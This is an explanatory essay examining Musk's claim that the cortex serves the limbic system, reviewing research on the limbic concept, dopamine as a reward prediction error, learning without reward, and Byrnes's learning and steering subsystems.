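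*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* rejects even a loose split between "primitive" and "cognitive" regions. It argues that all behavior depends on several regions at once, and that in mammals the cortex and the structures beneath it work together and evolve together. Parts that evolved together can still have different roles, as the heart and lungs do, but the argument makes it risky to credit the cortex with all of the intelligence.

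### A precedent that never happened

The ancestors of humans had a pallium, basal ganglia and a hypothalamus half a billion years ago, and these parts changed together from then on. At no stage did a finished, working brain acquire a far more intelligent part, after which the two had to start working together. If MacLean had been right about this, the brain would contain a close parallel to Musk's plan. An AI system really would be an addition of the kind MacLean imagined, because engineers would build and train it separately and then connect it to a brain that had worked without it.

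However, Premise 1 could be restated without the evolutionary history, as the claim that one part of the brain supplies drives and another, more capable part works out how to satisfy them. Salon, which lists Musk's remarks as an example of the lizard-brain metaphor, similarly allows that his larger point might still be right even though the analogy was misleading.

Cisek offers some support for this reduced premise. He describes the hypothalamus as the top-level controller of the body's general state, and the rest of the forebrain as extending that control into the world. Hunger, for instance, begins when nutrient levels leave the range the body needs, and foraging brings them back. Following Luis Puelles's anatomical scheme, Cisek places the cortex within an expanded subregion of the hypothalamus. If he is right, the cortex grew out of the system that meets bodily needs, and its service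 to the drives would be much less surprising than Musk finds it.

But in Cisek's account, several parts of the brain make decisions, rather than a single system. The hypothalamus selects between states such as feeding and resting, the midbrain between approaching and fleeing, the basal ganglia between types of action, and the cortex between particular movements. He also doubts that "cognition" is a separate system, so his account does not divide neatly into a part that wants and a part that thinks.

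## The limbic system: is there one seat of drives?

In Musk's version of premise 2, the cortex serves the limbic system. This is true only if the limbic system is a real part of the brain, distinct from the cortex, and the drives come from it. Neuroscientists have had reasons to doubt both conditions since the 1950s.

### From Broca's border to MacLean's system

The word "limbic" comes from the Latin for "border". In 1878 the French anatomist Paul Broca used it for a ring of cortex along the inner edge of each half of the brain. The ring includes the hippocampus, the cortex next to it, and the cingulate cortex, a long fold above the fibers that join the two halves. Broca found the ring in many different mammals and concluded that all mammals have it. According to MacLean, Broca thought the ring worked at an animal level, as a *cerveau brutal*, while the rest of the cortex was responsible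 for intelligence. He also saw strong connections between the front of the ring and the olfactory bulb, and guessed that the whole ring dealt with smell. Smell seemed unimportant in humans, so anatomy teachers paid the ring little attention.

In 1937 James Papez, an anatomist at Cornell, proposed that Broca's ring was involved in emotion. Researchers already knew that the hypothalamus mattered for expressing emotion, and the ring was the only part of the hemispheres with known strong connections to it. Papez described a loop that ran from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies, which are part of the hypothalamus, then to the thalamus, the cingulate cortex and back to the hippocampus. The loop did not include the amygdala. He thought that emotion built up in the hippocampus and that people felt it in the cingulate cortex. Some of his evidence came from rabies, as Rolls (2013) recounts in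 *Limbic systems for emotion and for memory, but no single limbic system*. The disease seemed to affect mainly the hippocampus and cerebellum, and patients suffered anxiety and fits of rage or terror.

MacLean found Papez's paper while trying to explain a form of epilepsy that often begins with a surge of emotion and causes no convulsions. He and a colleague had recorded brain activity from 12 patients, using electrodes inserted through the nose. In most patients, the abnormal activity was strongest at the electrodes nearest the hippocampus. MacLean visited Papez for three days in 1948 and published his theory of the "visceral brain" the next year. Physiologists objected that "visceral" referred only to glands and hollow organs, so in 1952 he switched to "limbic system". He defined it as Broca's ring plus its main connections with the brainstem, and included the amygdala.

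The 1949 paper already contains much of Musk's view. MacLean wrote that emotional behavior is still "dominated by a relatively crude and primitive system", although the intellect belongs to the newest part of the brain. He thought the intellect could not grasp what this system was doing because the system could not use words.

### The case against a single system

Problems with the theory emerged almost immediately, according to *Emotion Circuits in the Brain* (LeDoux, 2000). MacLean had considered the hippocampus too primitive for thinking, but in the mid-1950s researchers discovered that damage to it severely impairs long-term memory. The best-known case is a patient called HM, whose surgeons removed the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides. In *Criticisms of the limbic system concept*, Barrett notes that HM had trouble remembering events but no deficit in emotion or feeling. *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate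 networks for memory and emotion* (Bubb, Kinnavane and Aggleton, 2017) reports strong links between memory and every structure in Papez's loop.

Researchers also failed to agree on a rule for deciding what belongs in the system. Position does not work because some anatomists soon added parts of the midbrain and neocortex, well away from Broca's ring. A rule based on connections could include the entire brain, as Barrett points out. Evolutionary age fails because other vertebrates also have a forerunner of the neocortex. Cell arrangement fails too, because the usual candidates include both clumps of neurons and several types of layered cortex.

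That leaves function, but emotion also draws on much of the rest of the brain. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* pooled brain-imaging results and found that the pattern for each category of emotion spanned many systems, including ones for perception and memory. No single region or network was enough to identify an emotion; activity in the amygdala, for example, was not enough to identify fear. Barrett also cites a patient called Roger, who lost his limbic circuitry to a viral infection and still has feelings.

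LeDoux, who had already proposed dropping the concept in 1991, complains more generally that almost any result can count in the theory's favor. When a limbic area becomes active during an emotional task, researchers explain this by saying that limbic areas produce emotion. When one becomes active during a memory or reasoning task, they often assume that the task had an emotional undertone. In a 1992 review of the evidence, Rolf Kötter and Niels Meyer called the limbic system "a non-empirical explanatory concept for poorly understood brain functions".

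### Attempts to save it

Rajmohan and Mohandas (2007), in *The limbic system*, grant that nobody has proved the concept but keep it as a way of explaining various brain functions. Such a loose label may be useful in a clinic, but we can't use it to determine whether the cortex serves the structures it refers to.

Lennart Heimer and Gary Van Hoesen proposed a more exact definition in *The limbic lobe and its output channels* (2005). They enlarged Broca's lobe to include all the cortex that lacks the standard six-layered structure, along with most of the amygdala. Groups of cells at the base of the forebrain carry the lobe's output. This definition gives anatomists a usable rule, but it complicates Musk's claim that the cortex serves the limbic system. The enlarged lobe includes the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the insula, a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain.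 If these areas belong to the limbic system, Musk's claim partly means that some areas of cortex serve others.

The newest defense comes from Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*. Using brain measurements from 182 mammal species, they compared the size of each structure with the size predicted from the brain's core. Species with an unusually large olfactory system tended to have an unusually small neocortex, with a correlation of −0.63, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. They also tended to have a large hippocampus. The nine-banded armadillo, which forages by smell, has a hippocampus twice the expected size and a neocortex little more than a third of the expected size. The other limbic structures, including the amygdala, also tended to be large or small together.

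The team's explanation is that the two groups of structures store information differently. Artificial neural networks trained on sight, touch and sound developed orderly maps, in which neighboring units responded to neighboring parts of the input, while networks trained on smell and memory developed scattered maps. This is good evidence that the limbic structures have something in common, but what they share is a way of storing information, not the production of drives. The hypothalamus and brainstem are part of the core, and the team measured both the limbic system and the neocortex against it.

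| Version | Cingulate cortex | Hippocampus | Amygdala | Hypothalamus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's lobe (1878) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Papez's circuit (1937) | Yes | Yes | No | Part of it |
| MacLean's limbic system (1952) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heimer and Van Hoesen's limbic lobe (2005) | Yes | Yes | Most of it | No |
| Imam and colleagues' limbic system (2026) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

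Only the hippocampus is in all five versions, and it has one of the weakest claims to be a source of drives.

Rolls concludes that there are two systems. One consists mainly of the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the cingulate cortex. It learns which sights and sounds go with rewards or punishments, such as a taste or a pain. The other includes the hippocampus and the rest of Papez's loop, and it binds the parts of an event together so that any one of them can bring back the whole. The two systems are linked because an emotion can be part of a memory, but otherwise they work independently. If Rolls is right, Musk's claim could only apply to the first system.

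### Hunger, tiredness, anger and sex

Most of the urges on Musk's 2019 list lead back to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Hunger is the clearest case of a drive that depends on several brain areas. Neurons in the hypothalamus respond to the body's use of glucose, the stretching of the stomach and body weight, while the cortex helps determine how rewarding food is. In monkeys and humans, according to Rolls, the first cortical area to process taste registers what a food is and how strong it tastes, whether or not the animal is hungry. The orbitofrontal cortex computes how rewarding the food is, and its response falls once the animal has eaten its fill. In rats, fullness already affects taste signals at their first relay in the brain, so findings about rodent appetite may not fully apply to people.

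Tiredness has little to do with the amygdala or hippocampus. A clock in the hypothalamus keeps track of the time of day, and the chemical adenosine builds up in the brain while we are awake and increases the pressure to sleep. Other cells in the hypothalamus bring on sleep by quieting the cell groups that keep the brain awake, many of which are in the brainstem. The hypothalamus also controls the release of sex hormones, and an area at its front helps organize mating behavior. Most of the detailed evidence on that area comes from rodents.

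Anger is harder to place in the brain. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp assigned rage, fear and lust to dedicated networks, which *The embodied brain* locates in the brainstem, the thalamus and hypothalamus, and limbic structures. *What makes humanity humane* reports that removing the amygdala from animals changed how they fought, fled, fed and mated, and attributes these changes to a disturbed sense of what is familiar. On this reading, the amygdala helps determine what an animal directs its drives at, and the drives themselves could come from elsewhere.

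The amygdala also has to learn much of what it responds to. In the standard experiment, which LeDoux describes, a researcher plays a rat a tone and then gives it a shock. After a few repetitions, often just one, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and release stress hormones. Signals about the sound reach the amygdala's lateral nucleus from both the thalamus and the cortex, and its central nucleus triggers the reactions through the brainstem. The rat finds the shock bad without having to learn this, but it must learn that the tone means a shock is coming, and much of that learning happens in the amygdala.

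This makes the amygdala a poor fit for the "dumb" partner in Musk's comparison. It also doesn't seem to have stayed crude while the rest of the brain advanced. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* (Barger, Hanson and colleagues, 2014) reports that the amygdala's lateral nucleus is 37 percent larger in humans than predicted for an ape with a brain of human size, and the hippocampus is 50 percent larger. Both figures come from a single human brain, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

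Researchers also disagree about whether the older structures feel hunger or anger. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) argues that humans inherited a "defensive survival circuit", which detects threats and starts a response, but not a fear circuit. He thinks the cortex produces fear. By contrast, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks nervous systems gave animals primordial feelings such as hunger, pain and tiredness, which help them regulate their bodies, according to a review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*. If LeDoux is right, Musk's talk of keeping the limbic system happy can't be literally true, because the limbic system has no feelings. But the argument doesn't require it to be happy, since a circuit could set the cortex's goals without feeling anything.

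### Barrett's challenge to master and servant

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further than most critics in her 2017 book *How Emotions Are Made*, which argues that the brain runs a "body budget" largely by prediction. Limbic parts of the cortex predict what the body will need and send instructions to structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which adjust heart rate, hormones and the supply of glucose. Signals from the body then correct the predictions. For example, the brain has to adjust blood pressure as a person stands up, before it runs short of blood.

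If this is right, it is no longer clear which part serves the other. The cortex instructs the hypothalamus, but does so to keep the body supplied. Barrett also argues that the regions that look after the body cannot be separated from the rest of the brain, because every animal uses its senses, past experience and muscles for that purpose. She cites the psychologist Karl Pribram's remark that the whole brain could count as the visceral brain. Research on the amygdala supports a similar conclusion. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a continuous two-way exchange between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. Parts of the prefrontal cortex can strengthen the amygdala's responses as well as weaken them, and the amygdala influences attention and decisions.

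Critics think such views overstate the cortex's role. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* defends the central role of the limbic system against theories that reduce emotions to dimensions such as intensity and pleasantness. It argues that fear and anger differ in kind, even though both can be intense and unpleasant, and that animals are unlikely to have evolved to recognize their particular needs only by chance. This is a reasonable argument for specialized circuits, but a weaker one for the limbic system as a unit, since circuits for fear and anger could exist without belonging to one system.

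It also leaves Barrett's account of bodily regulation mostly untouched. A better answer to that account is that predicting a need is different from deciding what counts as one. The cortex may predict that blood sugar will drop and act early to prevent it, but it did not set the level at which low blood sugar becomes a problem. Similarly, accountants who warn that a company will run out of cash may end up giving orders to every department, but they are still working towards a goal they did not set. So Barrett's account is compatible with a cortex that serves the body's needs, but not with one that simply waits for an older layer to signal them.

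### What premise 2 should say

LeDoux would keep two of MacLean's ideas: that emotions involve fairly primitive circuits shared by mammals, and that thinking can sometimes run more or less independently of those circuits. Musk's argument requires little more than these. Rolls gives a reason to expect the primitive part of the brain to supply goals. He argues that genes do better to specify what is rewarding or punishing than to specify actions, because the animal can then learn which actions work in its environment.

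Premise 2 could therefore be that the cortex works largely to satisfy drives that come from innate circuits, many of them in the hypothalamus and brainstem. This version no longer depends on which structures count as limbic. The amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex would now mostly count as serving the drives rather than producing them, since much of their work is learning what will satisfy those drives.

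Hunger, sleep, sex and defense have partly separate circuits and often conflict, as when hunger keeps a tired person awake. This undermines Musk's assumption that the cortex serves a single master. A third layer built on the same plan would have to serve several drives at once, and something would have to determine which took priority.

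## How dopamine trains the brain, and how much of the cortex it trains

If the cortex works largely to satisfy innate drives, something has to connect its activity to those drives. The best-studied candidate is dopamine, a chemical that a small population of neurons in the midbrain releases into much of the forebrain. On the standard account, brief rises and falls in dopamine act as a teaching signal. A rise makes an animal more likely to repeat what it just did, and a fall makes it less likely. If this signal trains the whole cortex, premise 2 has a mechanism that neuroscientists can test, but if it trains only part of what the cortex does, premise 2 would have to be narrowed to match.

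### Learning from errors in prediction

An animal needs more than repeated pairing to learn that two things go together. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue along with the first. The rats learned little about the second cue, even though the outcome followed it just as reliably. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) credits this effect, called blocking, with cementing the view that animals learn when their predictions turn out wrong.

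In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into a learning rule for machines, called temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward lies ahead, and corrects it at every step using an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

- V(now) is the learner's present estimate of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less.
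- V(next) is the same estimate one step later.
- r is the reward that arrives during the step.
- γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. At 0.9, juice two steps away is worth 0.81 of juice now.
- δ (delta) is the reward prediction error.

After each step the learner adds αδ to V(now), so a negative δ lowers the estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that the learner corrects in one step.

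The rule follows from the fact that the reward ahead is whatever arrives in this step plus whatever comes afterwards. If the estimates are right, V(now) therefore equals r + γV(next) on average, and δ averages zero. If the average of δ stays above or below zero, V(now) is wrong, and the learner can start to correct it without waiting for the final outcome.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice follows one step later. Let the juice be worth 1, α be 0.5 and, for simplicity, γ be 1. Nothing predicts the light, so the estimate just before it stays at 0. When the light comes on, the error is 0 + V(light) − 0, which is the light's current value. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − V(light), because no further reward follows.

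| Trial | Value of the light at the start | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |
| 5 (no juice) | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | −0.9375 | 0.469 |

Over the first four trials, the error moves from the juice to the light. On the fifth trial, r is 0, so the error when the juice is due is 0 + 0 − 0.9375 = −0.9375, and the light loses half its value.

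### Monkeys, rats and finches

Dopamine neurons fire much like the error columns of that table. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the monkey got the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped well below its normal rate when the juice would have come.

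The drop is the most informative part because it came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to trigger it. The monkey's brain must have kept some estimate of when juice was due. Schultz and colleagues reproduced the drop in their model by giving each moment after the light its own adjustable value, though they conceded that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue over time.

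The match was incomplete, since only 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons fired in this pattern. These neurons responded similarly to a piece of apple and to juice, which is consistent with a signal that rates events on one scale without describing them.

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out that recordings alone cannot establish that the bursts cause learning. The best-known causal test, *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013), used Kamin's blocking design. Over about two weeks, rats learned that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. The rats already expected the sugar by then, so they should have learned little about the light.

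The team had used a virus to make the rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to laser light. Each time the sugar arrived, the team fired those neurons for one second, imitating the burst that an unexpected reward would have caused. The next day it presented the flashing light without sugar or laser. On the first trial, these rats spent more time at the port than rats in two control groups. One group had received the laser pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein, and the other had received the stimulation between trials, when it could not reinforce the cue.

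In a second set of experiments, Steinberg and colleagues tested the drop by replacing the sugar with water or with nothing. The control rats soon spent less time at the port. Rats whose dopamine neurons fired just when the sugar was due kept coming back, though less than before. In the version with no reward, they were still more persistent than the controls the next day, with the laser off.

These results are good evidence that a well-timed burst of dopamine activity can produce learning. The blocking result is fairly fragile, because the difference between the groups was clear on the first test trial but fell just short of statistical significance over all three. The experiment also does not show whether all learning from reward needs such a burst.

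Sugar and juice meet bodily needs, but much human behavior does not, which is a difficulty for Musk's argument. Songbirds suggest how the same mechanism could extend to such behavior. A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song and then practices until his own resembles it, without being fed for getting it right. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded 125 neurons in the dopamine region of 26 zebra finches. While a bird sang, they played a snippet of song-like sound over one chosen syllable in a little under half of its renditions, so that the bird heard itself make a mistake.

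Seventeen of the neurons responded. Their firing fell by 75 percent on average just after a distorted syllable and rose by 77 percent when the syllable was undistorted, as if the bird had come to expect distortion there. Ten birds then heard the sound over one syllable about half the time and over another about a fifth of the time. Undistorted versions of the first syllable raised firing by 67 percent, and those of the second by only 22 percent. The neurons did not respond to the same sounds when the bird was listening without singing, which suggests that the distortion was not unpleasant in itself and mattered only as an error in the bird's song.

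Dopamine behaves similarly when birds learn naturally, without any added mistakes. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) tracked 25 syllables in six young finches between the ages of 61 and 100 days, and measured dopamine in Area X, the part of the basal ganglia devoted to song. Dopamine rose after a rendition that was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than its previous 11 attempts, and fell after one that was further away. It also predicted which way the syllable would shift over the next few hundred renditions. These measurements are correlations, but in earlier experiments on adult finches, stimulating dopamine fibers in Area X during high-pitched renditions made the birds raise their pitch.

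Asterisk adds that the error signals subside when a male sings to a mate instead of practicing alone, so the brain applies the standard only at some times. The standard itself is a memory of another bird's song. Presumably an innate drive makes the finch want to copy its elders, but it learns what counts as success.

This helps Musk's argument but makes it harder to test. People who work at music or mathematics for no obvious bodily reward could be learning from the same kind of signal, so their behavior doesn't refute premise 2. But if any internal standard can count as a drive, every human pursuit will fit the premise. A defender then has to say which innate drive is behind a given pursuit and how that drive produced that particular standard.

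The finch evidence also doesn't support the idea that a single reward trains everything. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that fewer than 15 percent of the dopamine neurons in this region connect to the song system, and that these neurons carry the song error signal. The same noise can act as a penalty for one part of the brain, teaching the bird to change a syllable, and as an attraction for another, drawing the bird to the place where it hears the noise.

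### From cortex to striatum and back

The striatum, the input side of the basal ganglia, receives signals from nearly the whole cortex. It sends signals to the output side, whose neurons inhibit parts of the thalamus most of the time. When the right group of striatal neurons fires, it lifts that inhibition. The thalamus then excites the cortex, mostly its frontal areas, which makes the action or plan the cortex was already preparing more likely to go ahead.

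Dopamine acts on the first step of this loop, where fibers from the cortex meet striatal neurons. If a burst of dopamine arrives just after both have been active, it tends to strengthen the connection between them. Next time, the same pattern of activity in the cortex will release the brake more easily.

Someone in a kitchen might be thinking about both the kettle and the cookie jar. If the cookies turn out better than expected, the dopamine burst strengthens the path from seeing the jar to reaching for it, but what the person knows about the kitchen stays much the same. Training like this can give drives a lot of influence over behavior while leaving most of the cortex's knowledge unchanged.

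Experiments on choice are consistent with this account. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, mice looked at a stimulus and chose one of two sides for water. Before the outcome, their dopamine neurons signaled how much reward the mice expected, and afterward they signaled the prediction error. Learning depended on the dopamine activity after the outcome, but not on the activity before it.

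Zebra finches have a similar loop, which runs from Area X to the thalamus, then to a region that resembles mammalian cortex, and then to the area that controls the song muscles. Finches need this loop to learn a song but not to produce one, according to *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*. So an animal can learn a skill through a basal ganglia loop and later perform it without that loop.

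### Does dopamine change the cortex directly?

Some dopamine fibers bypass the loop. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to the frontal cortex as well as the striatum. In rats, some fibers also reach areas for hearing and movement, and experimenters have looked for their effects there.

Dopamine can change the map of sound in a rat's auditory cortex, where neighboring neurons respond best to neighboring pitches. In one experiment, seven rats heard a 9-kilohertz tone half a second to a second before an electric pulse stimulated their dopamine region. After 20 daily sessions, the share of the primary auditory cortex tuned to pitches near that tone had grown from about 23 percent to 33 percent, and the share tuned to pitches neighboring that range had shrunk. Rats that heard only the tone or received only the pulses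 showed no such change. Neither did rats given dopamine-blocking drugs before each session.

The order of the tones and the pulse also mattered. When one tone came just before the pulse and another just after it, the area for the first tone grew and the area for the second shrank. We would expect this difference between a cue that predicts reward and one that comes too late to predict it. So a reward signal can affect even an area that handles perception, at least when an experimenter supplies the signal artificially. The pulses may also have worked partly through other cells, since the dopamine region connects to other brain areas that can reshape the cortex.

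The motor cortex seems to need dopamine to learn. In *Dopamine in Motor Cortex Is Necessary for Skill Learning and Synaptic Plasticity*, Molina-Luna, Pekanovic and colleagues (2009) destroyed the dopamine fibers that end in rats' motor cortex. The rats then had trouble learning a new movement skill until the team supplied a substitute for the missing dopamine. The rats could still perform a skill they had learned earlier. Drugs that blocked dopamine receptors in the same area temporarily had a similar effect, and also reduced the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons.

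The motor cortex could need dopamine to learn the skill even if reward doesn't teach it what to learn. *Dopaminergic Meso-Cortical Projections to M1* (Hosp and Luft, 2013) lists several effects of dopamine that would fit this more modest role, such as making the motor cortex more excitable and switching on genes involved in learning.

To tell the two roles apart, researchers have to know what the dopamine signal in the motor cortex looks like while an animal learns. *The role of dopamine-sensitive motor cortical circuits in the development and execution* (Gorkowska-Nosal, Drwiega and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to measure it during the learning and performance of a skill, in mice learning to work a joystick for water. The case that reward sets the content of motor skills is therefore much less developed than the case that reward trains choices through the striatum.

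### Learning with no reward

Psychologists have known since the first half of the twentieth century that animals can learn without being rewarded. Rats that had explored a maze freely could use what they had learned when they later had a reason to. Until recently, researchers could not observe the cortex well during this kind of learning.

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded from 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice. The mice ran on a ball through two virtual corridors, one with pictures of leaves on the walls and the other with circles. One group was thirsty and could get water in only one corridor. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation only in that corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but was not thirsty and never got water.

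After training, many more neurons towards the middle of the brain distinguished leaves from circles. This change did not require reward, because it was much the same in mice that never got water as in the thirsty mice that did. It did not appear in mice that had run past plain stripes, so it came from seeing the pictures and not just from running in virtual reality.

The team also tested a finer distinction by introducing a corridor with a different section of the leaf photograph. This corridor never led to water, and the thirsty mice eventually learned not to lick there. In both groups, the neural responses to the two leaf patterns became more distinct, even though neither pattern had ever had any consequence for the mice that received no water.

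Reward did affect one region, the front part of the visual cortex. There, the thirsty mice had neurons whose activity built up in the rewarded corridor and stopped when the water came. This activity started rising several seconds before the first lick, and was higher when a mouse went on to lick than when it did not. The mice that got no water reward had no such signal.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the unrewarded learning was useful. Eleven new mice spent ten days running through the picture corridors without water rewards before they started the task. Most of them learned it much faster than five mice that had no such practice and seven that had practiced with stripes, although all three groups did well by the fifth day. The team compares this to pretraining an artificial neural network on unlabeled data before teaching it a particular task.

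*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compared many artificial networks with recordings from mice. The closest match was a network trained without labels or rewards. This suggests that the visual cortex might learn what such networks learn, which is to produce similar responses to altered versions of one image and different responses to other images. Networks that were better at naming objects did not match the recordings more closely.

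The visual cortex may still need dopamine to learn. Zhong and colleagues withheld water, which doesn't necessarily remove dopamine. Schultz and colleagues noted that dopamine neurons respond to new sights the first few times they appear, so a new corridor might trigger some release. The auditory results also seem to suggest that dopamine is needed, since a tone alone didn't change the map until the experimenters added stimulation. Perhaps a single repeated tone offers little to learn, while a mouse running past a photograph of leaves sees a rich, changing pattern. The two experiments also measured different things. The auditory one measured the area given to a pitch, and the visual one measured how well neurons tell pictures apart.

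Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that the drives trained everything in the cortex. The mice that got no water reward weren't thirsty and had nothing to gain from telling leaves from circles, but their neurons learned to do it anyway.

### What else dopamine might signal

Neuroscientists have become less sure that dopamine signals only reward. Dudhabhate and Costa call the similarity between dopamine activity and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect the standard theory to change greatly or disappear. Dopamine neurons behave differently depending on which region they connect to, and the pattern from the 1997 paper is clearest in those that connect to the lower part of the striatum.

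Some of the puzzles require only adjustments to the theory. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine climbs steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simple theory predicts no error there. The theory can account for this if estimated value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Another adjustment replaces the simple rule's single discount rate, γ, with a range of rates, because Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates. Together, such neurons could track both an imminent snack and a distant meal while still signaling errors about reward.

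Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine also tracked errors in these predictions, before either cue had anything to do with reward. Silencing dopamine neurons as one neutral cue is followed by the next can stop rats from linking the two.

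In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulating dopamine neurons helped rats link a cue with what came next, whether food or another meaningless cue, but did not make the cues valuable in themselves. The rats in the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues may therefore have gone to the port because the dopamine burst helped them learn that the flashing light meant sugar, rather than because it made the light attractive.

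*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a dopamine signal that reflects how unexpected an action is, regardless of the reward it brings. Such a signal could help build habits, because it would strengthen what an animal regularly does in a situation even if the reward no longer mattered.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) make a more radical proposal that abandons the temporal-difference rule. They argue that animals learn backwards, by working out from a reward which events tend to come before it. They devised eight tests to compare this theory with the temporal-difference account, and report that theirs fit all eight results. Dudhabhate and Costa treat it as one of several alternatives still under consideration, alongside the idea that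 dopamine marks whatever is salient.

These disputes matter for premise 2 because they separate the question of whether dopamine trains a part of the cortex from the question of whether reward does, which the older theory treated as one. If dopamine carried only reward errors, finding that it trained a part of the cortex would be good evidence that reward did. If it also carries errors about neutral events and actions, the same finding is much weaker evidence. Some of what dopamine teaches may be as unrelated to the drives as learning the way to a friend's house is to hunger.

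### Wanting and liking

Musk says that the cortex works to keep the limbic system happy. This description combines "wanting" and "liking", which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades are separate. Wanting makes an animal go after something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. Berridge's work with rats suggests that dopamine is important for wanting and much less so for liking.

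Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, which gives experimenters a rough measure of liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips at sugar as they did before. Certain opioid-like chemicals in small regions deep in the brain, by contrast, can increase the lip-licking. In addiction, people come to want something more without liking it more.

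Steinberg and colleagues got a result compatible with this when they tested whether their laser had simply made the sugar taste better. They gave rats sugar water in two flavors, grape and tropical punch, and fired the dopamine neurons whenever the rats drank one of them. When the rats could later choose freely between the two, they had not come to prefer that flavor. The same kind of burst had changed where rats went when a light flashed, apparently without making the sugar taste better.

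The formula also makes dopamine an unlikely measure of happiness. A monkey that gets exactly the juice it expects has a prediction error of zero, however much it enjoys the juice. If the cortex learns from such errors, it learns to pursue what has turned out better than predicted, and it soon stops learning from a reliable pleasure. "Keeping the limbic system happy" is therefore a poor description of the training, even where the training works as Musk's argument requires.

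### What reward decides

Reward most clearly influences choice: the results from monkeys, rats and mice all show that it affects which cues an animal acts on and which actions it repeats, and the loop through the striatum explains how. Reward also considerably affects attention. In 2011 the psychologist Brian Anderson and colleagues paid people for finding circles of certain colors, then gave them a different search in which color didn't matter and earned them nothing. Circles in the color that had paid best still slowed them down.

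Reward also influences knowledge, but mostly indirectly, through choice and attention. Hunger may lead someone to explore an unfamiliar town and to notice the bakeries but overlook the banks. The person still learns the layout from the town itself, much as the mice learned about leaves from the walls of the corridor. A reward prediction error could hardly teach them the layout, because it is a single number that shows only how much better or worse than expected a walk was.

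This makes premise 3 less mysterious than Musk finds it. Simple drives can direct a clever cortex because the cortex can learn most of what it knows without them. The drives only have to affect how it uses that knowledge, and a crude signal can do that even if the circuits producing it contain nothing like a map or a plan.

The same division of labor also means that learning more about the world does not make the cortex more likely to serve the drives. The mice that ran without water learned to tell the corridors apart before they had anything to gain from it, and they used that knowledge as soon as water appeared. They could presumably have used it just as well to avoid a shock, because knowledge gained without reward is not tied to any particular drive.

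## A revised picture: a part that learns and a part that steers

Innate drives are the obvious candidate for what determines how an animal uses such knowledge. But the circuits behind these drives formed before the animal had learned anything, and they contain nothing that represents a leaf or a mortgage. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has explained in detail how such circuits could still direct a brain full of learned ideas. His account is probably the strongest modern version of premise 2.

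In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post last revised in 2026, Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain has two subsystems that get their abilities in different ways. The learning subsystem starts out useless, with more or less random output that might make a baby twitch, but experience adjusts its connections until it can recognize faces and plan trips. The steering subsystem comes with most of its circuits in place, and one of its functions is to send the signals that train the learning subsystem.

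| | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Main structures | Cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum, most of the basal ganglia | Hypothalamus and brainstem, with contributions from the pallidum, an output region of the basal ganglia |
| What it supplies | A model of the world, plans, skills, predictions | Reflexes, drives, training signals |
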